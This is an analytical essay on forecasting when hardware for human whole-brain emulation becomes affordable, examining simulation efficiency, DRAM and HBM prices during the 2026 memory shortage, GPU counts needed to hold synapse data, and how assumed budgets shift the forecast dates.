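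The neurons are simple integrate-and-fire models. Signals arrive without the delays of real nerve fibres, and the network does not learn. It averages about 560 synapses per neuron, but neurons in the cortex receive 1,000 connections each and those in the cerebellum 100. A real brain would average about 2,000 synapses per neuron if it has 170 trillion in total.

Those regional figures add up to 23.9 trillion connections, half the published total. Lu and colleagues probably counted each connection twice, since the model has two kinds of receptor for signals that excite a neuron and two for signals that inhibit it. If so, the network has about 280 connections per neuron.

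The memo gives the speed as 1/120 of real time, but this applies only when neurons average 30 spikes per second. At 15 spikes per second, one simulated second took 78.8 seconds, and at 7 it took 65 seconds. The lowest rate gives the fairest comparison, because neurons in the cortex average about one to five spikes per second.

The GPUs ran far below their peak speed. The machine's theoretical peak was 126 petaFLOPS, or 9 teraFLOPS per GPU. *Digital Twin Brain*, the team's technical account, reports speeds for separate steps of the calculation. The fastest step, which computes the currents flowing into each neuron, ran at 0.15 teraFLOPS, or 1.7% of peak. The steps that add up incoming spikes reached 0.05% of peak at best. The team attributed the gap to the sparseness of the spikes, which prevents a GPU from reading its memory in long, orderly runs.

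Sources disagree about whether the simulator stores information on individual synapses. Golosio and colleagues write that it does not, whereas *Digital Twin Brain* describes tables listing the source, type and strength of every connection. The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, or about nine bytes per connection if each is counted once. That is tight but may be enough for such tables. If the simulator doesn't store them, a model that learns would need considerably more memory and memory traffic than this run suggests.

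Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, noted that the run covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses using about a tenth of the FLOPS of an exascale machine. They inferred that today's largest computers are about large enough to model every synapse. That is reasonable, but such a model would still run dozens of times too slowly. They also expected that adding learning and realistic dendrites would greatly increase the computation needed.

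### An effective price-performance

These runs allow a forecaster to replace the advertised speed per dollar with one that simulators have reached. The Roadmap's requirement for a spiking network, 10¹⁸ FLOPS, amounts to one operation per synapse a thousand times a second. Giving each run credit at the same rate puts its speed in the same units as the requirement, however many operations the computer really performed. For the Fudan simulation at its lowest firing rate,

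47.8 × 10¹² synapses × 1,000 / 65 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS

The team published no price for its GPUs, but the GPUs have about the same memory capacity and bandwidth as Nvidia's V100, which cost around $10,000 in 2020. At that price, the chips would have cost about $140 million in total. Dividing the speed by this total gives about 5 million FLOPS, or 5 megaFLOPS, per dollar. The table shows the same calculation for two of the other runs, using the launch price for the RTX 4090 and leaving out servers and networks.

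| Run | Synapses | Advertised megaFLOPS per dollar | Effective megaFLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square millimetre of cortex, one RTX 4090 | 0.3 billion | 52,000 | 690 |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 V100s | 24.2 billion | 1,600 | 5 |
| Fudan simulation, 14,012 GPUs | 47.8 trillion | 900 | 5 |

The effective figures are 75 to 310 times lower than the advertised ones. The two runs on many GPUs agree closely, but partly by luck, because they used different tick lengths and firing rates. The Fudan network also has far fewer synapses per neuron, so counting only synapses puts it at a disadvantage. The single graphics card is about 130 times better value than the Fudan machine per synapse, but only about 19 times better per neuron.

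Hardware for the Roadmap's spiking network would cost $1.1 billion at the Fudan machine's advertised price-performance, and about $190 billion at its effective price-performance, assuming that cost grows in proportion to speed and synapses. Lu and colleagues found that ten times the synapse density needed about nine times the hardware, which is close to proportional. If a whole brain could run as efficiently as the square millimetre does on one card, the hardware would cost about $1.4 billion. Most of the potential improvement therefore lies in getting chips to exchange spikes more efficiently, which better software and faster links could both help achieve.

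The hardware date also depends on whether the projection uses advertised or effective speed. If growth continues from the Fudan machine in 2023 at the 32-bit GPU rate of tenfold every 8.17 years, $1 million would buy the spiking network's hardware in about 2048 at advertised speed and about 2066 at effective speed. That 18-year difference is for the simplest level of detail. More detailed neuron models might use the chips better, but the Fugaku run, which used such models, was hardly more efficient than the LineShine run.

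### Cheap graphics chips, then and now

The consumer GPU price that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008 worked out on paper to 5,000 megaFLOPS per dollar, nearly 500 times Roadrunner's figure. Fifteen years later, the RTX 4090 run achieved 690 effective megaFLOPS per dollar, about a seventh of the 2008 GPU figure.

Comparing the GPUs' effective speed with Roadrunner's Linpack speed would understate the GPUs' advantage, because Roadrunner would also have run a brain simulation well below its benchmark speed. A test on matched networks is more informative. When Lu and colleagues simulated 2 to 10 million neurons on one GPU and on one ordinary processor, the GPU was about ten times faster, although they used different software for each. If the two chips cost about the same, GPUs reduce the cost by one order of magnitude rather than almost three. On the Roadmap's supercomputer trend, that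 brings the date forward by 3.7 years instead of ten, so the authors were right to keep the lower price out of their main tables.

Matrix circuits could become more useful if researchers replaced the equations for a neuron with a small trained neural network. The memo considers compressing all or part of an emulation in this way. If one trained network could stand in for every neuron of a given type, the chip would fetch its weights once and apply them to millions of neurons, which tensor cores do fast. Delivering the spikes would be as slow as before, though, and the trained network might need so many more operations than the equations that it saved nothing. The memo offers no figure for the computation saved, because its author could not estimate it. The author thought a compressed emulation could probably reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but was much less confident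 about months or years.

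## Memory prices and the cost of holding an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be less of a constraint than processing. They estimated that $1 million would buy enough memory for an electrophysiological model in 2019, but enough commodity processing only in 2068. Sandberg left storage out of his 2014 model for the same reason, but added that a fuller model would have to estimate how future storage and processing trends correlate.

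By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips, ahead of processing power, to be the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains. If they are right, the premise that memory becomes affordable no later than processing is doubtful, at least for some levels of detail.

### Why memory became a bottleneck

Computer speed has grown much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that had 41 teraFLOPS and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has 1.74 exaFLOPS and 5.4 petabytes, about 42,400 times the speed but 540 times the memory.

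We can compare a machine's ratio of memory to speed with the ratio an emulation needs. If the machine's ratio is lower, the machine runs out of memory before it runs out of speed. The GPU estimates in the previous section use the five-compartment model in the table.

| Machine or model | Gigabytes per teraFLOPS |
|---|---|
| Earth Simulator has | 244 |
| El Capitan has | 3.1 |
| Nvidia H100 has (32-bit, general units) | 1.2 |
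| Roadmap's spiking network needs | 8 |
| Roadmap's electrophysiological model needs | 0.001 |
| Roadmap's metabolome model needs | 0.0001 |
| Five-compartment model needs, clock-driven | 0.19 |
| Five-compartment model needs, event-driven | 7.7 |

For a spiking network, memory has replaced processing as the limit. The Earth Simulator had 30 times as much memory per teraFLOPS as the network needs, while El Capitan has less than half the required amount. For the Roadmap's electrophysiological model, El Capitan has about 3,000 times more memory per teraFLOPS than necessary, so processing remains the limit. Sandberg's model centred on that level of detail, where his decision to leave out storage still looks reasonable.

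Better algorithms have also made memory scarcer relative to computing power. Event-driven simulation cuts the arithmetic of the five-compartment model about 40-fold, but each synapse still takes up the same number of bytes.

A shortage of memory on each chip also makes the links between chips a bottleneck. About 5,200 H100s could do the arithmetic for the event-driven model, but about 34,000 are needed to hold it in memory. Spreading the model over more chips means more spikes have to travel between them.

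All these ratios use advertised speeds, which overstate how fast the processors run in practice. At the effective speed of the Fudan simulation, a real-time spiking network would need about 19 million of that machine's GPUs, which together would have 38 times as much memory as the network needs. With today's software, slow communication is therefore a bigger expense than memory capacity. But memory capacity sets a minimum cost, which will matter more as simulators become more efficient.

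### The Roadmap's date against real prices

The Roadmap's spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes, or 8 million gigabytes, of memory. At p dollars per gigabyte, this memory costs 8p million dollars. It would cost $1 million at 12.5 cents per gigabyte, or 8 gigabytes per dollar.

Ordinary computer memory never came close to that price in 2019. It cost roughly $3 to $4 a gigabyte, so the network's memory would have cost $24 million to $32 million. The price has since risen. In September 2025 a 64-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary memory, cost about $240. A year later it cost $1,300 to $1,400, according to *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026).

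Prices for bare chips are similar. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) gives the average October price of an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) chip of DDR4, the previous generation of memory. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) lists spot prices for 27 November, which are the prices buyers without a contract pay for immediate delivery.

| Price | Dollars per gigabyte | Cost of 8,000 terabytes |
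|---|---|---|
| Implied by the Roadmap for 2019 | 0.125 | $1 million |
| Typical price in 2019 | 3 to 4 | $24–32 million |
| DDR5 kit, September 2025 | 3.75 | $30 million |
| DDR5 kit, September 2026 | 20 to 22 | $160–175 million |
| DDR4 chip, October 2026 average | 27.50 | $220 million |
| DDR5 chip, November 2026 spot price | 30 | $240 million |
| DDR4 chip, November 2026 spot price | 43 | $340 million |

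The forecast was too low by a factor of about 24 to 32 in 2019 and is now too low by a factor of 160 to 340. A serious project would probably pay more than these prices for server memory that corrects its own errors. In 2024, when prices were still low, Burke and colleagues paid $1,060 for 128 gigabytes of such memory, or about $8 a gigabyte.

The size of the forecast's error depends partly on how many synapses a brain has. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 1,000 trillion, while the newer estimates in the previous section use 170 trillion. At the Roadmap's eight bytes per synapse, the lower count requires 1,360 terabytes, which would have cost $4 million to $5.4 million in 2019 and about $41 million at the DDR5 spot price. With that count, the 2019 forecast was off by a factor of four or five.

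### How the trend flattened

Ordinary computer memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, published in 2020, found that the price had fallen about tenfold every five years since 1957. This is close to the Roadmap's 4.8 years, so Sandberg and Bostrom had described the past accurately. But after 2010 the price fell much more slowly, at a rate where a tenfold drop would take about 14 years.

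Most long DRAM price series rely on data collected by John McCallum. The Roadmap's fit and the AI Impacts trend both use his data, as does Stanford's *Memory Prices* for the years up to 2024. AI Impacts also used a graph from the market research firm Objective Analysis.

The 14-year figure is less certain than the five-year one because DRAM prices can double or halve within a couple of years, which would greatly affect a trend measured over a single decade. At a rate of tenfold every 14 years, the price falls by a factor of about five in ten years. Doubling the final price would raise the estimated time for a tenfold fall to 24 years, and halving it would lower the estimate to 10 years, which is still twice as long as the Roadmap assumed.

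A rough check over a longer period gives a similar answer. Working backwards from 12.5 cents a gigabyte in 2019 at the Roadmap's rate implies a price of about $40 in 2007. Buyers paid $3.75 in September 2025, about a tenth of that, so a tenfold fall took 18 years, or about 15 after adjusting for inflation.

One reason for the slowdown is that a memory cell has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect it, which makes the cell hard to shrink. Processors had no equivalent problem and could also gain speed from better designs. In 2008 memory per dollar was growing faster than commodity processing per dollar. Since then it has grown more slowly than the 32-bit speed of GPUs, which took 8.2 years to improve tenfold.

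The next table combines both trends for a $1 million budget. The memory dates assume tenfold growth every 14 years, starting from either the DDR5 kit price of September 2025 or the DDR5 spot price of November 2026. The processing dates use the 32-bit GPU rate, starting from the RTX 5090 in October 2026 at either its launch price of $1,999 or its market price of $9,400.

| Level of detail | Memory, price before the surge | Processing, launch price | Memory, late 2026 price | Processing, late 2026 price |
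|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 2046 | 2037 | 2060 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 2047 | 2069 | 2061 | 2075 |
| Metabolome | 2075 | 2094 | 2089 | 2099 |

The premise holds for the two more detailed models but fails for spiking networks, where enough memory becomes available 9 to 18 years after enough processing power. If processors stayed as inefficient as they are now, the premise would also hold for spiking networks, but only because enough processing power would then become available so late.

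### Ordinary DRAM, high-bandwidth memory and flash

Computers use several kinds of memory, and a cheaper kind might make the Roadmap's date achievable. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips placed right beside a processor and joined to it by thousands of connections. AI accelerators use it because it delivers data much faster than ordinary DRAM. Flash, the memory in solid-state drives and USB sticks, keeps its contents without power and costs far less than DRAM, but it is much slower.

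A useful measure of speed is the time a device takes to read its entire contents once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads about 3 terabytes per second, so it takes 0.027 seconds. A server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM that reads half a terabyte per second takes 3 seconds. A fast 4-terabyte flash drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second and takes nearly ten minutes.

| Kind of memory | Dollars per gigabyte | Cost of 8,000 terabytes | Time to read everything once |
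|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM4, forecast for 2027) | 24 to 44 | $190–350 million | 0.027 seconds (H100) |
| Ordinary DRAM (late 2026) | 27.50 to 43 | $220–340 million | about 3 seconds |
| Flash (November 2026) | 0.22 | $1.7 million | about 10 minutes |

The HBM4 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit is a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It is close to the price of ordinary DRAM. HBM would normally be much more expensive, because a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to an executive at the memory maker Micron cited by Rojas. Manufacturers sell much of their HBM under long contracts, while spot prices for ordinary chips have risen sharply. If both prices hold, a silicon wafer used for ordinary DRAM would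 earn about three times as much as one used for HBM, which would give manufacturers a reason to make less HBM or charge more for it.

In practice, HBM comes attached to an accelerator, so an emulation project can't buy it by the gigabyte. The Fudan machine's GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total and would have cost about $140 million, or $625 per gigabyte. A whole supercomputer can be cheaper per gigabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of a typical top machine at $600 million, and at that price El Capitan's memory would cost about $110 per gigabyte. These prices include the processors, which the emulation also needs.

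Unlike DRAM, flash reached the Roadmap's price roughly on time, with consumer drives selling for around 10 cents a gigabyte by 2019. Burke and colleagues bought a 4-terabyte drive for $390 in 2024. At that price, the 2,000 drives needed to hold the spiking network would have cost $780,000. The same drive now costs $1,100, which raises the total to $2.2 million.

### Is a shortage evidence about the trend?

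The price surge of 2025 and 2026 came mostly from AI companies' demand for HBM, not from the cost of making memory. The three dominant manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have moved factory capacity to HBM to meet this enormous demand, leaving less for everything else. The research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, found that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price per unit shipped must have risen about 4.5-fold.

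Memory has become a large part of the cost of AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year and will make up 68% next year. This affects any forecast of emulation based on hardware prices, because the AI boom makes arithmetic cheaper by funding better chips but also makes emulation projects compete with the world's richest companies for memory.

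The shortage may be temporary because high prices attract new supply and put off buyers. Edaily's *중국칩 물량 공세·수요 위축…메모리 의존 높은 韓 수출 비상* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers are already expanding aggressively and demand is weakening, so prices of basic products are rising more slowly. In November the price of basic flash fell for the first time in 23 months, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), though the price of PC memory reached another record. TrendForce expects all types of flash to get cheaper from the second quarter of 2027.

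DRAM will probably take longer. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 still add up to a rise of 8% to 31% over the year, with prices levelling off in the second half. 권 reports that SK Hynix has in effect sold its output through 2029, counting contracts still under negotiation, and that Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028. Rojas cites Deloitte, a consultancy, which doesn't expect much new factory capacity before 2029 or 2030.

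Some observers think the cycle of shortage and glut may be over. Burke and colleagues argue that manufacturers can now suppress it by signing larger and longer contracts with fewer customers. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that AI buyers care less about price than earlier customers did. But such contracts last only a few years, while emulation forecasts cover decades. Prices could stay high permanently only if Chinese and other competitors kept passing up very large profits.

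The flattening after 2010 is therefore better evidence for a long-range forecast than the shortage, because it lasted more than a decade and included both high and low prices. The shortage matters more for the starting point. Extrapolating from the late 2026 price at 14 years per tenfold fall gives a date of 2060 for the spiking network's memory, 14 years later than extrapolating from September 2025. If the price instead returned to its 2025 level in 2030 and then resumed its slow fall, the date would be 2050.

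The shortage still matters, because a project that buys memory in 2027 has to pay 2027 prices. The surge has also reversed many years of price declines for now. In August, TechSpot reported on a chart by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that shows memory prices back at 2007 levels, roughly where the Roadmap's forecast began.

### How many GPUs it takes to hold a brain

The memo that estimated nine million GPUs for a clock-driven emulation also counts how many GPUs would be needed for memory capacity alone. It gives each of 170 trillion synapses 16 bytes:

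170 × 10¹² synapses × 16 bytes ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes = 2.7 petabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs about 34,000 of them. The 86 billion neurons, at 80 bytes each, take up only about 7 terabytes, or 0.3% of the total.

This model cannot form long-term memories. To do so, it would also have to store each synapse's recent activity and any changes still in progress, which by the memo's estimate would double the storage per synapse to 32 bytes. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 recovers much of the space, though each synapse's four-byte connection label stays the same size. The table lists the combinations.

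| Model | Bytes per synapse | Total memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term learning, 32-bit | 16 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| No long-term learning, 16-bit | 10 | 1.7 petabytes | 21,000 |
| Learning, 32-bit | 32 | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| Learning, 16-bit | 18 | 3.1 petabytes | 38,000 |
| Learning variables in 32-bit, the rest in 16-bit | 26 | 4.4 petabytes | 55,000 |

The memo rounds the GPU count for the fully 16-bit version with learning to 40,000. The last row may be more realistic, because 16-bit numbers cause rounding problems for learning.

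The memo's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 GPUs. It assumes that the emulation can leave out enough weak synapses to shrink the model to about 2 petabytes, though holding that much would take 25,000 GPUs at 80 gigabytes each. Nobody has validated this kind of pruning in a biophysical brain simulation. Until somebody does, 40,000 to 55,000 GPUs is the better range for an emulation that learns.

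Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 11,000 of them could hold the 3.1-petabyte model. El Capitan could also hold it, with 2.3 petabytes to spare. Memory capacity is still an obstacle to cheap emulations, but no longer to a single demonstration on a national supercomputer, provided that 18 bytes per synapse is enough.

### Ways to need less memory

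Compression is the least risky option, but its gains are limited. Much of a synapse's record is the label for the neuron it connects to. Suppose a neuron has k connections among N possible partners. Recording which partners it has takes at least about

log₂(N · e / k) bits per connection

where e is about 2.718. With 2,000 connections and 86 billion possible partners, that is 27 bits, compared with the 32 bits in the memo's format. If all the partners were among the nearest million neurons, it would be only about 10 bits. This would save nearly three bytes out of 18, or 15%, and the processors would have to do extra work to decode the labels. Larger savings would have to come from storing the synapse's state more coarsely. The Roadmap allowed only one byte for each variable, but whether learning works at that precision is an open question.

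Pruning could save much more. A few synapses are very strong and many are weak, so the memo suggests that deleting the weakest 50% to 90% might shrink the model by a factor of two to ten. This is risky because many weak inputs can add up to a strong effect, and a weak synapse can't become strong through learning if the model has deleted it. For an emulation of a particular person, researchers would have to show that the pruned model still has the same memories and learns in the same way. They could start by comparing pruned and complete models of a small animal's brain.

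Another trick is to recalculate the connections instead of storing them, which is how Izhikevich's 2005 simulation could run on just 27 processors. At the Roadmap's eight bytes per synapse, its 10¹⁵ connections would have filled 8,000 terabytes. Izhikevich made them random and had the program regenerate them whenever it needed them. A random-number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so each neuron got the same partners every time. Regenerating the connections made the simulation slow, and one simulated second took about 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days.

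Regenerating synapses instead of storing them works for a random network because a short program can describe all of its wiring. A particular person's wiring has no such description, and the emulation has to preserve the differences between that person and everybody else. Regenerated synapses also cannot learn unless the computer stores the changes. A project could perhaps generate the predictable part of the wiring from cell types and positions and store only the exceptions, but nobody knows how much of a human brain's wiring is predictable in this way.

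The remaining option is slower memory. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that updating all the stored data would take longer and longer, because disc storage per dollar grew tenfold every 3.5 years while disc access times took 29.3 years to improve by as much. DRAM access times improved tenfold only every 18.9 years. They suggested that emulations might need many processors, each with its own memory, which is roughly how GPU clusters now work.

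In an event-driven simulation where neurons average one spike per second, the computer must read each synapse about once per simulated second. HBM can do this faster than real time. The DRAM server described above would run at least three times slower than real time, and probably dozens of times slower, because the synapses are scattered across its memory and it must also write the updated values back. That speed might be acceptable for a first experiment.

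Flash is a poor choice for an emulation that learns, because its cells wear out after a few thousand rewrites. A synapse that changes once a second would reach 3,000 rewrites in 50 minutes. A network with fixed synapses avoids this because it can store their strengths in flash and only read them. At current prices, the drives for the Roadmap's spiking network would cost about $2 million, but simulating one hour would take about 24 days even with the drives reading at full speed.

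## How much money the forecast assumes

Large institutions can already afford enough memory and processors for some kinds of human brain emulation, but most other buyers can't. The date when the hardware becomes affordable therefore depends on the buyer's budget, and forecasters have assumed budgets that differ by a factor of a million.

### The budgets forecasters chose

The smallest common budget is $1,000, roughly the price of a home computer. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) used it to predict that cheap machines would match the brain's power in the 2020s. Moravec expected supercomputers to get there sooner, probably within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to make one artificial person when human beings were plentiful and cheap. Scientists needed those machines for problems that nothing else could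 solve. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and he took $1,000 as a plausible price.

His requirement was 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. He thought this was probably too little to simulate individual neurons, so his date isn't a forecast for brain emulation. The argument about budgets still applies to emulation.

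Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on that and hoped for a supercomputer like those in the weapons laboratories. He switched to a $10,000 computer in the mid-1980s and a $1,000 one in the 1990s. The budget he assumed fell more than a millionfold in about 25 years, largely because he kept losing hope that anyone would pay for a bigger machine.

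In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil also used $1,000. He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. He expected that capacity to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, which means the price falls tenfold every 2.8 years. With hardware improving this fast, the choice of budget hardly matters, because a home user gets the power of a supercomputer little more than a decade later.

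Prices have fallen much more slowly than that. Reaching Kurzweil's figure in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would take about 190 RTX 5090 graphics cards, which would have cost about $380,000 at the launch price and would cost $1.8 million at the October 2026 price. His date was therefore roughly right for a buyer with $1 million, but far too early for one with $1,000.

In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, AI Impacts argues for the larger figure. It expects somebody to build a human-level AI by the time the hardware costs about $1 million, if not before, and notes that this threshold is a thousand times Moravec's. Sandberg and Bostrom also chose $1 million for their main tables, with $1 billion as the alternative.

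Sandberg later replaced the single budget with a range. Each run of his 2014 model draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a third of the draws fall below $10 million and a third above $100 million. The median is about $32 million and the mean about $145 million. He suggested that data on real research funding could improve this part of the model. The range stays the same in every year, and the economist Robin Hanson has complained about forecasts that hold funding fixed.

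### How many years the money buys

Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by D years, so a larger budget makes more difference when hardware improves slowly. The table shows this for an electrophysiological emulation needing 10²² FLOPS, starting from the RTX 5090 at its October 2026 price. It uses two growth rates, one from the Roadmap's supercomputer trend and one from GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

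| Budget | What it stands for | Date if D = 3.7 years | Date if D = 8.17 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | A home computer | 2059 | 2099 |
| $1 million | A machine that competes with a worker | 2048 | 2075 |
| $32 million | The median of the 2014 range | 2043 | 2063 |
| $600 million | A typical top supercomputer | 2038 | 2052 |
| $1 billion | A "Manhattan project" | 2037 | 2050 |
| $30 billion | A very large AI data centre | 2032 | 2038 |

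Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion brings the date forward by 11 years at the faster rate and almost 25 at the slower one. The slowdown in hardware has therefore made the budget one of the most important inputs, although it gets much less attention than the brain's computing requirement. All the dates are too early because they are based on the cost of the cards alone and assume the cards run at peak speed.

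The first emulation may also come long before emulations are cheap. If a project spends $1 billion on its machine, hardware prices must fall a thousandfold before a copy costs $1 million. At the GPU rate, society would have about 25 years between the first emulation and when emulations could compete with ordinary workers.

Researchers could also share a machine instead of buying one. If a $600 million supercomputer lasts five years, or about 260 weeks, one week on it accounts for $2.3 million of the purchase price. A project with that much money could use a machine worth 260 times its budget for that week. A 260-fold increase in budget is about 2.4 orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by about nine years at the faster rate and 20 at the slower one.

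There are good precedents for this. The mouse-cortex simulation in 2025 used 92% of Fugaku, and Feng and colleagues used most of LineShine. Moravec's doubt about tying up expensive machines was reasonable for an artificial worker, but public laboratories lend such machines for experiments on the brain. A week might be enough to test whether an emulation responds and remembers as the original did. It would be too short to learn how the emulation changes over months, and much too short if the emulation is meant to go on living.

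### Budgets that grow

A project that starts in 2040 may have more money than one that starts today. Suppose its budget rises by s tenfold steps a year. As with the largest supercomputers, growth in spending adds to growth in speed per dollar, so the time for a tenfold increase in affordable computing power is

D(effective) = 1 / (1/D + s)

Suppose the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 7 years (D = 7) and budgets double every two years. Hardware then adds 1/7, or about 0.14, tenfold steps a year, and budget growth adds s = log₁₀(2)/2, or about 0.15. Together they make the computing power a project can afford grow tenfold every 1/(0.14 + 0.15), or about 3.4, years. An emulation that is six tenfold steps away would take 42 years on a fixed budget and about 20.5 years on the growing one.

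But a budget of $1 million would have to grow to about $1.2 billion in those 20.5 years. Only the budget in the year of purchase affects the date. If growth stopped at $100 million, hardware prices would have to fall 10,000-fold, which would take 28 years, exactly as long as if the budget had been $100 million from the beginning. Forecasters who assume growing budgets should therefore state the final budget and who would pay it, because even a growth rate that looks modest can lead to a very large sum.

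AI companies show how fast budgets can rise for a while. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. With D at 7 years, fourfold growth gives an effective decade time of 1.3 years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so growth that fast can't last: four more years of it would take the company's annual spending to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of the American economy.

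Industry-wide growth in computing capacity also reflects both better price-performance and larger purchases. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Price-performance for AI chips has grown by about 49% a year. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from buying more chips, and it accounts for more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. An emulation project benefits from the better chips but not from other buyers' larger orders.

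Kurzweil's model also includes growing spending, but on computing across the whole economy. In the model, this spending adds to knowledge about building computers, which makes price-performance improve faster and faster. A measured D already includes any such effect, so counting the AI boom as both faster hardware progress and a larger emulation budget would be a mistake unless emulation projects actually receive more money.

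### Buying, owning and renting 20,000 GPUs

The 20,000 Nvidia H100s from the previous section hold 1.6 petabytes in memory. That is enough for an emulation that can learn, but only if heavy pruning works. The cost of the GPUs depends strongly on how the project pays for them.

Price guides compiled by IntuitionLabs put one H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026 and a server with eight of them at $250,000 to $320,000. The fleet needs 2,500 servers, which would cost $625 million to $800 million. Counting only the chips would underestimate this by a fifth or more.

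By a rough estimate, owning the machine for five years costs around $1 billion, including the servers but not interest or the network that links them. If each GPU draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the fleet draws 30 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity cost about $105 million. If a data centre costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 20 years, five years of it cost $90 million. Staff and repairs, at 4% of the server price each year, add $125 million to $160 million over the same period.

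EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the rental price of an H100 as $2.95 an hour on 28 November. The table compares the options.

| How the project pays for 20,000 H100s | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips alone | $500–620 million | $11,000–14,000 |
| Buying complete servers | $625–800 million | $14,000–18,000 |
| Owning and running them for five years | $0.95–1.15 billion | $22,000–26,000 |
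| Renting for five years | $2.6 billion | $59,000 |
| Renting for one week | $9.9 million | $59,000 |

The hourly figures for buying and owning assume constant use for five years. Renting costs more than twice as much per hour, because the price has to cover idle time and the owner's profit, but it is far cheaper for a short experiment. Buying becomes cheaper after about two years of continuous use. A hardware date based on a $1 million budget could therefore be the date when that sum buys the machine or the date when it rents one briefly. At current prices, $1 million rents this fleet for 17 hours.

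Newer chips would cost less to buy but not to rent. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $3.99 million for a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. Seventy-eight racks would have as much memory as the 20,000 H100s and cost about $310 million, less than half the price of the H100 servers. Even at peak, their 32-bit speed would be barely enough for the event-driven model described earlier. Renting the equivalent number of B300s at $10.85 an hour each would cost about $60,000 an hour, almost the same as renting the H100s.

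Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, is worse value for a project that mainly needs memory capacity. In the same estimate, Morgan Stanley prices a Rubin rack at $7.8 million. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as the previous generation, so holding the emulation in memory costs nearly twice as much, although the memory is much faster.

### Who would pay

Current funding for brain emulation could not pay for any of these machines for long. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on emulation. Funding for the field is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. If it were $30 million, a year's entire funding would rent the 20,000 GPUs for three weeks, and buying the servers would take 21 to 27 years of funding. Zanichelli and colleagues put funding for basic neuroscience as a whole at about $0.5 billion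 a year, though a broader definition would give several times that.

AI companies spend far more than emulation research receives. Akash Network also reports that, according to an estimate by the news site The Information, a 17% price rise would add at least $5 billion to the hardware bill for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. That implies a bill of about $29 billion, roughly a thousand times the current annual funding for emulation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends $30 million on computing in less than seven hours.

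These sums show that companies can finance, build and power machines big enough for some emulations. A gigawatt of GB300 racks could hold dozens of copies of the 1.6-petabyte model, but would be more than 200 times too slow for the Roadmap's electrophysiological model, because the racks offer much less 32-bit speed per dollar than graphics cards do. If that speed per dollar grew at the GPU rate, a $29 billion AI data centre would be fast enough in about 2046, eight years later than the graphics cards in the earlier table.

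Someone might plausibly use such a machine for emulation. The 20,000 H100s are little more than 0.1% of the AI computing power in use worldwide, so a company or government could spare them without giving up much. It is also risky to assume that a field's funding will stay small. Moravec gave up on an Apollo-sized AI project in the 1970s, but AI companies now spend roughly that much every few weeks. Forecasters in 2008 who assumed that AI budgets would stay the same would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude.

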